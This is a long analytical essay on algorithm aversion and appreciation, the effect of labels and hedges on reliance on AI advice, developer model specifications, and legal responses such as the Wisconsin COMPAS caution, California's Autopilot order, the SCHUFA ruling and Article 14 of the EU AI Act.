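In the first of Dietvorst's five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to forecast each applicant's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Participants read that the model was sophisticated and "put together by thoughtful analysts".

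The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts about students and learned the right answer after each, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose to use either only their own forecasts or only the model's for ten more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

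People who had seen the model's forecasts were significantly less likely to bet on it. The result was the same in the three other experiments that varied what people saw. Two of these used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, in which participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both human and model forecasts saw the model do better, yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to choose it. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even those who had seen the model do better chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform.

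In the largest experiment, with 1,036 people, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, and 55% did if they had. So seeing its errors put some people off, but many avoided the model without having seen any.

Watching the model err also lowered participants' confidence in it, from about 3.1 to about 2.6 out of 5 in the first study. Participants who saw themselves make larger errors than the model's lost little confidence in their own forecasts. After seeing the model perform, people were about equally confident in it and in themselves, and most then bet on their own forecasts.

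### Giving the same advice more weight

Logg and colleagues gave two groups the same advice on each question, but told one group it came from people and the other that it came from an algorithm. The table gives the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight: human | Weight: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
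| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 275 participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how a stranger would rate a date | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight, repeated with a student sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The difference was modest but hard to dismiss, at just over 0.4 standard deviations for the photograph and dating tasks. The advice was an average of other people's estimates, so in the first three tasks the researchers could truthfully credit it either to those people or to an algorithm that had averaged their estimates. The last comparison is harder to interpret because participants could reasonably think that one other person was a worse source than a calculation.

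Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict the result of the dating task. On average, respondents expected people's advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but it got about 0.11 less.

A person can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still prefer their own judgment to both. A participant who gives the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45, for example, ends up closer to their original guess than to the advice. If that participant had to rely entirely on one source, as in Dietvorst's studies, they might choose their own guess. The same person could therefore show algorithm appreciation in one experiment and algorithm aversion in the other.

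### Why the results differ

Logg's participants never learned whether the advice was right before they revised. Participants in Dietvorst's studies who had no practice were in a similar position, and Logg and colleagues point out that they either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two teams therefore largely agree about people who have not yet seen an algorithm fail. Seeing a failure doesn't always make people reject an algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra (1999) in which people still preferred the advice of an "expert system" after it had erred.

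A second difference is whether the alternative to the algorithm is the participant's own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people and Dietvorst's airline task, without showing anyone's past performance. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in a stranger. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment cannot explain all of it, because Dietvorst's participants also abandoned the model for another person's forecasts after seeing it err.

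That attachment may be stronger in professionals. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 online workers and 70 U.S. national security professionals. The online workers gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals were less accurate than the online workers. A vendor who tests a label on the general public could easily overestimate its effect on trained operators, who may discount advice from any source.

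Another proposed explanation is that aversion grows when a task seems subjective, since people think algorithms overlook individual circumstances. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) attributes this idea to Castelo and colleagues (2019). Logg's results fit it poorly. Judging a romantic date is highly subjective, yet the algorithm label raised the weight of advice almost as much as it did when participants guessed how much someone weighed. Chacon's participants likewise followed an "algorithm" over a "chatbot" on questions of attraction.

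But other studies that Logg and colleagues cite found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. A friend knows what someone finds funny, whereas the 48 strangers in the dating task know nothing special about the person. Subjectivity may matter mainly when the human adviser has personal knowledge that the algorithm lacks.

Hou and Jung (2021) looked instead at how expert each source is said to be. This would explain much of the disagreement between studies, because "a human" is a random participant in some experiments and a doctor in others. People have good reason to treat the two differently. A dispatcher choosing between an algorithm's advice and a person's, for example, should consider whether that person is a passer-by or a driver with twenty years' experience.

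Longoni and colleagues (2019) reported that people prefer a human medical provider to an AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalyzed their data and found this preference only when the two providers had performed equally well. When people knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. This is some evidence that stating an AI's record can reverse what looks like a general dislike of machines.

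Three experiments with about 820 people in total compared a human expert, an "artificial intelligence" and a "decision support system". Participants received recommendations from one of the three about loans, X-ray scans or chemical containers, then made the final decision themselves. They trusted the human most in all three tasks. In the X-ray task, average trust was 83 for the human, 66 for the AI and 70 for the decision support system. Detecting something in an image is hardly subjective, so the human's stated expertise explains the higher trust better than the subjectivity of the task does, although the experiments had no human novice for comparison.

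Calling the machine an "AI" or a "decision support system" made no significant difference to trust in any of the three tasks. Participants held the human more responsible than either machine, and did not hold the "AI" more responsible than the "decision support system". In the loan task, they trusted the human more but departed from the recommendation by about the same amount regardless of its source.

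Participants' preferences changed when they imagined applying for a loan themselves. They then favoured either machine over the human to assess their application, perhaps because they expected a machine to be less biased. Staff may therefore say in a survey that they want machines to judge them fairly, yet still prefer a human colleague's advice at work.

### Acting on advice and looking on

These experiments also differ in whether participants have to act on the advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that separates the two situations. People generally preferred a human's recommendation when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated its content. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt distant,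 for example because it had little personal relevance.

This only partly explains Logg's results. Her participants had to act on the advice, but little was at stake in predicting a song's chart position, so one would expect a weak preference for human advice. Instead, they preferred advice from algorithms. The low standing of the human advisers, who were anonymous participants, probably accounts for some of the remaining difference.

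An operator is between the two positions. A loan officer, for example, has to act on the software's output, but the loan is somebody else's. A firm that asks staff what they think of sample outputs is treating them as onlookers, and staff who accept the outputs then may stop accepting them once they have to sign off on decisions.

### Telling job seekers that an algorithm chose them

In *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching*, Bana and Boudreau (2023) ran an experiment with 4,534 students at an American university, who received emails suggesting that they apply for one of eight short-term jobs. Employers had chosen keywords, and software had matched these to students' LinkedIn profiles, so the match could truthfully be credited to either the employer or an AI. Each student was randomly assigned an email that credited the AI, credited the employer, or didn't mention the source.

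The AI label lowered the share of students who clicked on the job by 2.3 percentage points, or about 28% of the average click rate of 8.2%. (The draft's introduction mistakenly gives the drop as 8.2 points.) Naming the employer made almost no difference compared with naming nobody, which suggests that students assumed a human source unless told otherwise.

This is unusually good evidence that a label can change behaviour outside the laboratory, among people who had never seen the system fail. The reason is less clear. Students may dislike algorithms. They may also have expected more competition, because software can invite thousands of people as easily as ten. In that case, it was rational to treat the label as information about their chances.

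Bana and Boudreau also considered whether students expected an AI to make poorer matches. They thought this unlikely because the label discouraged students in the fields employers wanted most about as much as it discouraged others. This argument assumes that strong candidates already know they are strong, but a strong candidate who is unsure might still doubt an AI's choice.

Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics reacted less to the label (a drop of 1.5 points, not statistically significant) than other students did (4.8 points). Bana and Boudreau see this as a sign that familiarity with algorithms reduces aversion, but the difference between the two groups was not significant either. Clicks also measure only interest in a job, and a busy student might click less without applying less.

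### The expectation that machines are nearly perfect

A common explanation for the harsh response to machines' errors is that people expect machines to be almost perfect and humans to be fallible. Psychologists call this the *perfect automation schema*. Because a machine's mistake violates this expectation, it reduces trust more than a human's mistake does.

Some of Dietvorst's participants had very unrealistic expectations. Those who had seen no forecasts thought the airline model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They also expected to get nearly 17 right themselves, when people got about 2. They overestimated both forecasters, and the model by more in absolute terms. Participants who had seen the model perform lowered their estimate for it to about 15, which was still far too high.

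Losing more trust after a broken promise can be perfectly rational, as a short calculation shows. Suppose routing software is either excellent, with 1% of its schedules wrong, or mediocre, with 20% wrong. One dispatcher has read a glowing brochure and thinks the chance that it is excellent is 90%. Another has read a modest one and thinks the chance is 50%. Both then see a single wrong schedule and update by Bayes' rule:

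| | Chance it is excellent: before | After one error | Expected error rate: before | After one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing brochure | 90% | 31% | 2.9% | 14.1% |
| Modest brochure | 50% | 5% | 10.5% | 19.1% |

The first dispatcher loses more confidence but still expects fewer errors than the second. High expectations therefore explain why trust falls steeply, but not why it falls below the trust of people who expected less, as it did among the drivers who had read an overstated description of cruise control. Something else has to change for trust to fall that far, such as the operator's opinion of whoever made the claim.

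The three experiments with human and machine advisers are also evidence against the idea that people generally believe machines are perfect. Half of the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation, which tended to lower trust, but no more for the machines than for the human. People also rated the advisers as less reliable than they were. In the X-ray task, they put reliability at 77% when the advice had been right at least 90% of the time. The human adviser in these experiments was an expert, and a belief in perfect machines may show up more easily when the human is a novice. Since people can expect either too much or too little of a machine, a description that states a realistic error rate gives them a figure to adjust their expectations towards.

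### What a name changes after a failure

When software sends a van to a closed bridge, the dispatcher has to decide whether the software will repeat the mistake. In Weiner's attribution theory (1985), people look for the cause of a bad outcome and ask who or what controlled it and whether it is stable. A stable cause will produce the same failure in similar circumstances, while a temporary one may not.

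*How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* applies this theory to the names of systems. The paper reports three studies in which users responded more favourably to an error when the system was described as "AI" than when it was described as "algorithmic". "AI" suggested a complex system that learns, while "algorithmic" suggested a simpler one that follows rules. A dispatcher who thinks the software follows fixed rules would expect it to send the next van to the same bridge, whereas one who thinks it learns might see the mistake as a one-off.

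This explanation fits what Dietvorst's participants believed. They rated the model as better than a human at weighing information consistently, but worse at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. A name that implies learning suggests that the machine has one of the advantages people usually reserve for humans. The explanation may also account for how "AI" can be the least trusted of the machine terms in Langer's call-centre story and still protect a system after a failure, since a user can think little of a system and still expect it to improve.

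The more forgiving response is justified only if the system does learn. If the vendor updates the software once a year, the system will send the van to the closed bridge again tomorrow. A dispatcher who expects the system to correct the error, because of the product's name, has less reason to check for it. In this case the name reduces algorithm aversion by creating a false belief.

For systems that do not qualify as "AI", *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* recommends explaining why the error occurred and pointing out how complex the task is. The explanation is more useful. A dispatcher who learns that the map did not include yesterday's closure knows which routes to check next time, while a reminder that routing is complex applies equally to every error and doesn't help with any of them.

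### Letting people adjust the output

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tried a different remedy. They suspected that people dislike being unable to intervene when they think a model is wrong about a case. In the first study, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. All of them read that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own.

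Only 32% of participants chose the model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20. Those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. People with the option to adjust were more accurate overall and earned larger bonuses, because more of them used the model.

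The 32% is less than half the 66% who chose the algorithm over themselves in Logg's airline experiment. The tasks differed, and so did the descriptions, since Logg's participants read nothing about the size of the model's errors. An average error of 17.5 percentiles sounds bad to someone who doesn't know that their own error is likely to be larger. Stating a system's error rate without the human rate may therefore discourage people from using the system, much as seeing it make an error does, though neither experiment tested this.

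Participants chose whether to use the model before they had adjusted anything, so the groups differed at that point only in what they had read about their own role. Those who were told they could adjust the model really could, and later did. Still, the result suggests that a vendor whose customers can already edit every schedule might gain by saying so clearly. In later studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that how much people were allowed to adjust the model made no difference to whether they used it. People who could adjust the model were also more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it after learning how it had performed.

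Bohlen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 280 people, who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. They also tested whether explanations would help by showing half of the participants charts of how each factor, such as temperature, affected the model's prediction. Everyone read that the model's average error was 80 bicycles.

Participants were again more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions. Of those who could change them by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose the model, compared with 51% of those who could not change them. The charts made little difference, with 64% choosing the model after seeing them and 60% without them. Explanations may still be useful. Participants saw the charts once, before they started, and Bohlen and colleagues calculated that it would take almost 1,300 people to reliably detect an effect on accuracy as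 small as the one they found.

The errors show what adjustment can and can't do:

| What participants could do | Average error (bicycles) |
|---|---|
| Take the model's prediction unchanged or ignore it | 128 |
| Change the prediction by up to 50, or ignore it | 110 |
| See every prediction and change it freely | 100 |
| The model alone | about 80 |

Adjustment improved results by getting more people to use the model, not by improving its predictions. Even people who saw every prediction did worse on average than the model would have done alone. However, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, so some people knew which ones to change. Limiting the size of changes reduces the damage from bad corrections, but it also prevents an operator from fixing a large error. For example, an operator who can only move the arrival time by ten minutes can't reroute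 a van that the software has sent to a closed bridge.

### More reliance is not better calibration

Researchers often count a remedy as a success when people use the algorithm more. This makes sense if the algorithm is always better than the person, as it nearly always was in Dietvorst's tasks. But one of Logg's experiments shows that people can rely on an algorithm more without being better calibrated. The 671 participants knew that their advice came either from one person picked at random from a pool of 314 or from an algorithm that used all 314 people's estimates. To be most accurate, they should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way towards the person's estimate and 34% towards the algorithm's, which fell short of the ideal by 26 and 66 percentage points.

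Even more reliance would have been better in that experiment. But an operator whose system is right in some cases and wrong in others needs to vary the weight given to its advice from case to case, and a label cannot do that. Suppose a dispatcher estimates that two trips will take 100 minutes each, and the software predicts 140 for both because of roadworks. The first route does have roadworks, and the trip takes 140 minutes. The roadworks on the second route ended yesterday, so that trip takes 100. A new label raises the weight the dispatcher gives the software's prediction from 0.30 to 0.45, the difference Logg and colleagues found in the photograph task. The dispatcher's estimate for both trips then rises from 112 to 118 minutes, which is closer to the actual time for the first trip but further from it for the second.

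| Trip | Error at weight 0.30 | Error at weight 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks real (140 minutes) | 28 | 22 |
| Roadworks over (100 minutes) | 12 | 18 |
| Average | 20 | 20 |

The label has increased reliance by half without changing the average error. If the software were right about four such trips in five, the average error would fall from 24.8 to 21.2 minutes. If it were right about one in five, the average error would rise from 15.2 to 18.8 minutes. In every case, the dispatcher gives the false warning and the true one the same weight. The dispatcher could tell which of the two to believe if a note showed when the software last updated its list of roadworks.

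## Hedges, warnings and rules about how systems may be described

If an AI system's name or job title can make operators check its work less, a correction might make them check it more. The system can print "I'm not sure" above its answer, a court can require a warning, and a regulator can ban a word used to describe the system. These remedies are cheaper than redesigning the system, but they can fail unnoticed because a person may read a warning, believe it and carry on as before.

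### Hedges in a system's own words

Language models produce descriptions of themselves along with their answers, most commonly hedges. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two wordings of a hedge. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, either unaided or with answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Some answers included a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and others an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but...").

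First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it, and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because participants relied less on the system's wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. That doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better, since one result can be significant and another not even when the true effects are close.

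The wording of a hedge could plausibly make a difference, though. "I'm not sure the bridge is open" prompts a dispatcher to ask somebody else, while "it's not clear whether the bridge is open" suggests that nobody knows. The first wording is more useful, but it is also more anthropomorphic because it presents the software as a speaker with doubts.

People respond strongly to the exact words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

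| Opening | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect only four people. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. "I would answer it's" expresses no particular level of confidence, yet people relied on it as often as on "I'm fairly sure". They seem to give an answer the benefit of the doubt when it doesn't indicate confidence, as they did with the lie-detecting AI whose accuracy they didn't know.

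A hedge that makes people reject an answer helps only if the answer is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and opens each with either "I'm sure it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Suppose also that people rely on the two openings at the rates above and have no other way to tell a good answer from a bad one. The results then depend on where the hedges fall:

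| Hedged answers | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% |
| 25, spread evenly (5 wrong, 20 right) | 67% | 33% |
| 25, mostly on errors (15 wrong, 10 right) | 25% | 23% |
| All 100 | 4% | 96% |

The second and third rows use the same hedging words equally often. The evenly spread hedges in the second row reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, as a blanket warning would. The hedges in the third row, which track the system's errors, reduce over-reliance much further and increase under-reliance less, but they are information about the case and not just a choice of wording. A vendor who wants the third row's result has to do the engineering work of improving the system's estimate of its own reliability.

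In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI whose certainty was sometimes high and sometimes low. They remained confident in their own decisions even when the AI's certainty was low, averaging about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.9 when it was high. The difference was small but reliable. Participants reported much the same confidence and reliance whether they received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation.

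*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no visible effect of tone on reliance. The experiment varied how warm an AI's replies were and how much they drew on the user's personal context. In every condition, between 38% and 44% of participants had switched from approving to rejecting after the conversation. People who trusted the AI's competence more were somewhat more likely to follow it, but there was no evidence that warmth or personal context affected reliance through trust.

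Claims about what kind of thing a model is have less predictable effects. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing a model as a companion changed people's beliefs about its mind. The effect on reliance was less clear. The paper also examined whether such messages change how people respond to correct or incorrect, and consistent or inconsistent, explanations, and it reports "nuanced effects."

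Links to sources might increase scrutiny more than hedges do, since they give the user something to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on citations. Access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but citations can also raise trust when the cited source barely supports the claim. A dispatcher who sees "source: highways agency" under a road closure may take the link as proof without opening it.

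### What developers ask their models to say

Two large developers publish documents on how their models should behave, including how they should present themselves. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Its remedies for mistakes include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, OpenAI said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

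According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the document on August 18, 2026, adding a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. Self-description now has its own section, alongside the older advice on uncertainty.

In its Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from "root", which nobody can override, to "guideline", which context alone can override. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 version as putting "Do not lie" at user level and "Express uncertainty" at guideline level. A firm that builds a dispatching assistant and asks for one-line answers could therefore lose the assistant's hedges without asking for false confidence.

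The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, including by encouraging independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Businesses may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

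OpenAI favours the word "tool" in its text, and the experiment with ALEX-3 gives some reason to prefer that word in firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts. The two companies say much the same about the user's own judgement. Both companies' texts are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledged in October 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the specification.

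*SpecEval* (2025) gives some idea of the gap. The audit ran 2,360 prompts, based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 16 models and used language models to grade the replies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on matters such as giving regulated advice. Both companies have since released newer models and new versions of the documents, so the percentages are out of date. The audit also measured what models wrote, not whether users who read a well-calibrated sentence go on to check anything. Testing that requires experiments like Kim's.

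### The warning that Wisconsin requires

Courts faced this problem earlier, with risk scores. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser offences. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Loomis argued that the court had violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its method secret, so he could not challenge it.

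The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016 but attached conditions. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must caution the judge that:

- the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often;
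- the software compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers designed it for decisions by prison and probation authorities, and not for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons for the sentence. Unlike the caution, which only changes what judges read, these restrictions limit how they may use the score.

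The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *State v. Loomis* doubted that the caution would make judges sceptical. The caution mentions criticisms of the software without indicating how strong they are, and most judges cannot evaluate the software themselves. They are also under pressure to use it.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the caution in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used fifty past cases where it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the risk of reoffending with the machine's advice, said how confident they were and decided whether to grant bail.

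The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their bail decisions. They also didn't make participants better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, so legal jargon was not the obstacle. Telling people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were also made essentially no difference.

A warning can change a participant's risk estimate without changing their decision. Suppose a participant's own estimate is 45%, the machine's is 80%, and the participant refuses bail whenever the combined estimate exceeds 50%. With a weight of 0.4 on the machine's estimate, the combined estimate is 45 + 0.4 × 35 = 59%. If the warning lowers the weight to 0.3, the combined estimate falls to 55.5%, and the participant still refuses bail. The decision changes only when the weight drops below about 0.14.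 Researchers who collected only estimates would have concluded that the warning worked.

Another cause of the failure to identify reoffenders is that most of the caution applies equally to every score, so it gives a judge no reason to doubt one score more than another. The Wisconsin text is always the same, unlike the updates that helped McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, which varied from one approach to another.

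The experiment is a limited test of the law. It involved bail decisions, while Loomis concerned sentencing, and its lay participants saw only a summary of a case, far less than judges see. Their decisions also affected nobody's liberty. Judges might take the caution more seriously because their decisions do, or less seriously after reading it many times.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

A warning adds to a description without changing it, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) challenged the description itself. Its November 2023 complaint concerned Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in advertising from 2021 onwards. The advertising also said that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although the cars needed an attentive driver throughout.

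SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* carries the DMV's account of what followed. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the finding that "Autopilot" was misleading and violated state law. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that no suspension would follow. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

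Tesla then sued to overturn the order and regain both names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Its main argument is that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". It had also argued that its marketing is constitutionally protected speech, according to Jacobs's *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing*. The DMV replied that Tesla had agreed to stop misleading consumers and was now challenging the order anyway, as quoted in Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising*.

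It is for the courts to decide whether the DMV's order was lawful. But research can help settle whether repeated warnings cancel a misleading name, which is partly an empirical question, and the driving research counts against Tesla. The AutonoDrive drivers knew that they had to watch the road but still expected too much of the car. A Tesla customer could likewise remember all of the company's statements and still overestimate the system, although a name alone may have less effect than the whole style of marketing used in that experiment.

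The effect of "(Supervised)" is also unclear. The new name keeps the original claim and adds a correction in brackets, so it is partly a renaming and partly a warning. Tesla went further in October 2026, when it was backing away from the "Full Self-Driving" brand to help win approval for the system in Europe, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

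California's order restricted advertising and did not change how any car drives. In 2023, the US road safety regulator required a change to the cars themselves when it ordered a recall of nearly two million Teslas because their driver-assistance features did not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update, and Jacobs reported in December 2025 that the agency was still examining whether it had worked. A ban on a word in advertising protects future buyers, whereas an update reaches people who bought the car years ago and have never doubted what "Autopilot" means.

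### When a score counts as a decision

A firm can avoid rules about decisions by describing its product as information. The European Union's highest court considered such a description on December 7, 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It added that it merely supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions.

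The case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. If the bank makes the decision and SCHUFA only provides information, Article 22 does not apply to SCHUFA.

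The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also noted that, under SCHUFA's reading, the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know the method, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it would not have made a decision.

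Under the ruling, the legal category depends on what the bank does with the output, not on what the supplier calls it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed bankers in a similar situation, who had to explain refusals they hadn't made.

But "draws strongly" is hard to measure. If a bank's staff agree with the score in 95% of cases, they may be deferring to it or reaching the same conclusions from the same payment records. Recording staff's own assessments before they see the score would separate the two, but few banks do this. A bank could also respond to the judgment by having an employee approve each refusal, but this would be a real check only if the employee actually reviewed the case.

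### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names, especially with systems that provide information or recommendations for people to act on. The legislators did not assume that a system is safe just because a person formally makes the decision, and the cockpit experiments with status displays support their view.

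Awareness is the weakest of these requirements. A provider could try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and the jurors who read Wisconsin's caution were aware of the machine's limits but decided no better. The power to reverse an output or stop the system concerns the system's function and is useful, but it doesn't help an operator who never sees a reason to use it. For remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

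The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment already apply.

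### Green's objection to nominal oversight

Ben Green, who with Chen had shown that risk scores shift people's priorities, thinks such laws rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage a person to oversee an algorithm. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad output and override good output. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a system it could not defend on its merits, point to the official who signs each case, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

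Human oversight can even add errors. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. A reviewer who reverses 20% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones corrects 20 errors and creates 27, leaving the bank with 107 wrong decisions instead of 100. The bank can still truthfully say that a human reviewed every application. "A human makes the final decision" is also a role description, and it may lower scrutiny by applicants, judges and the public, just as calling a system "optimal" may lower a dispatcher's.

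One reply is that catching errors is only part of the overseer's job. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other parts, including giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected and bearing responsibility. An applicant may reasonably want to explain a bankruptcy to a human overseer even if the overseer is no more accurate than the software. But this supports human involvement only where the overseer has the authority to act on the explanation, because otherwise the refusal will stand.

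Another reply, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), accepts Green's evidence but draws a narrower conclusion. It argues that oversight can work if the overseer has the power to intervene, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. Many of the failures Green describes involve people who lacked one of these, most often the knowledge. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots did better once they had that knowledge, so the failures are not all inevitable. But a law requiring effective oversight doesn't guarantee that a busy loan office will create these conditions.

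Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to public review. A bank could test its oversight by planting known errors among the applications and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only one in five, the bank would have to change the system or the reviewers' job, regardless of how it describes them.
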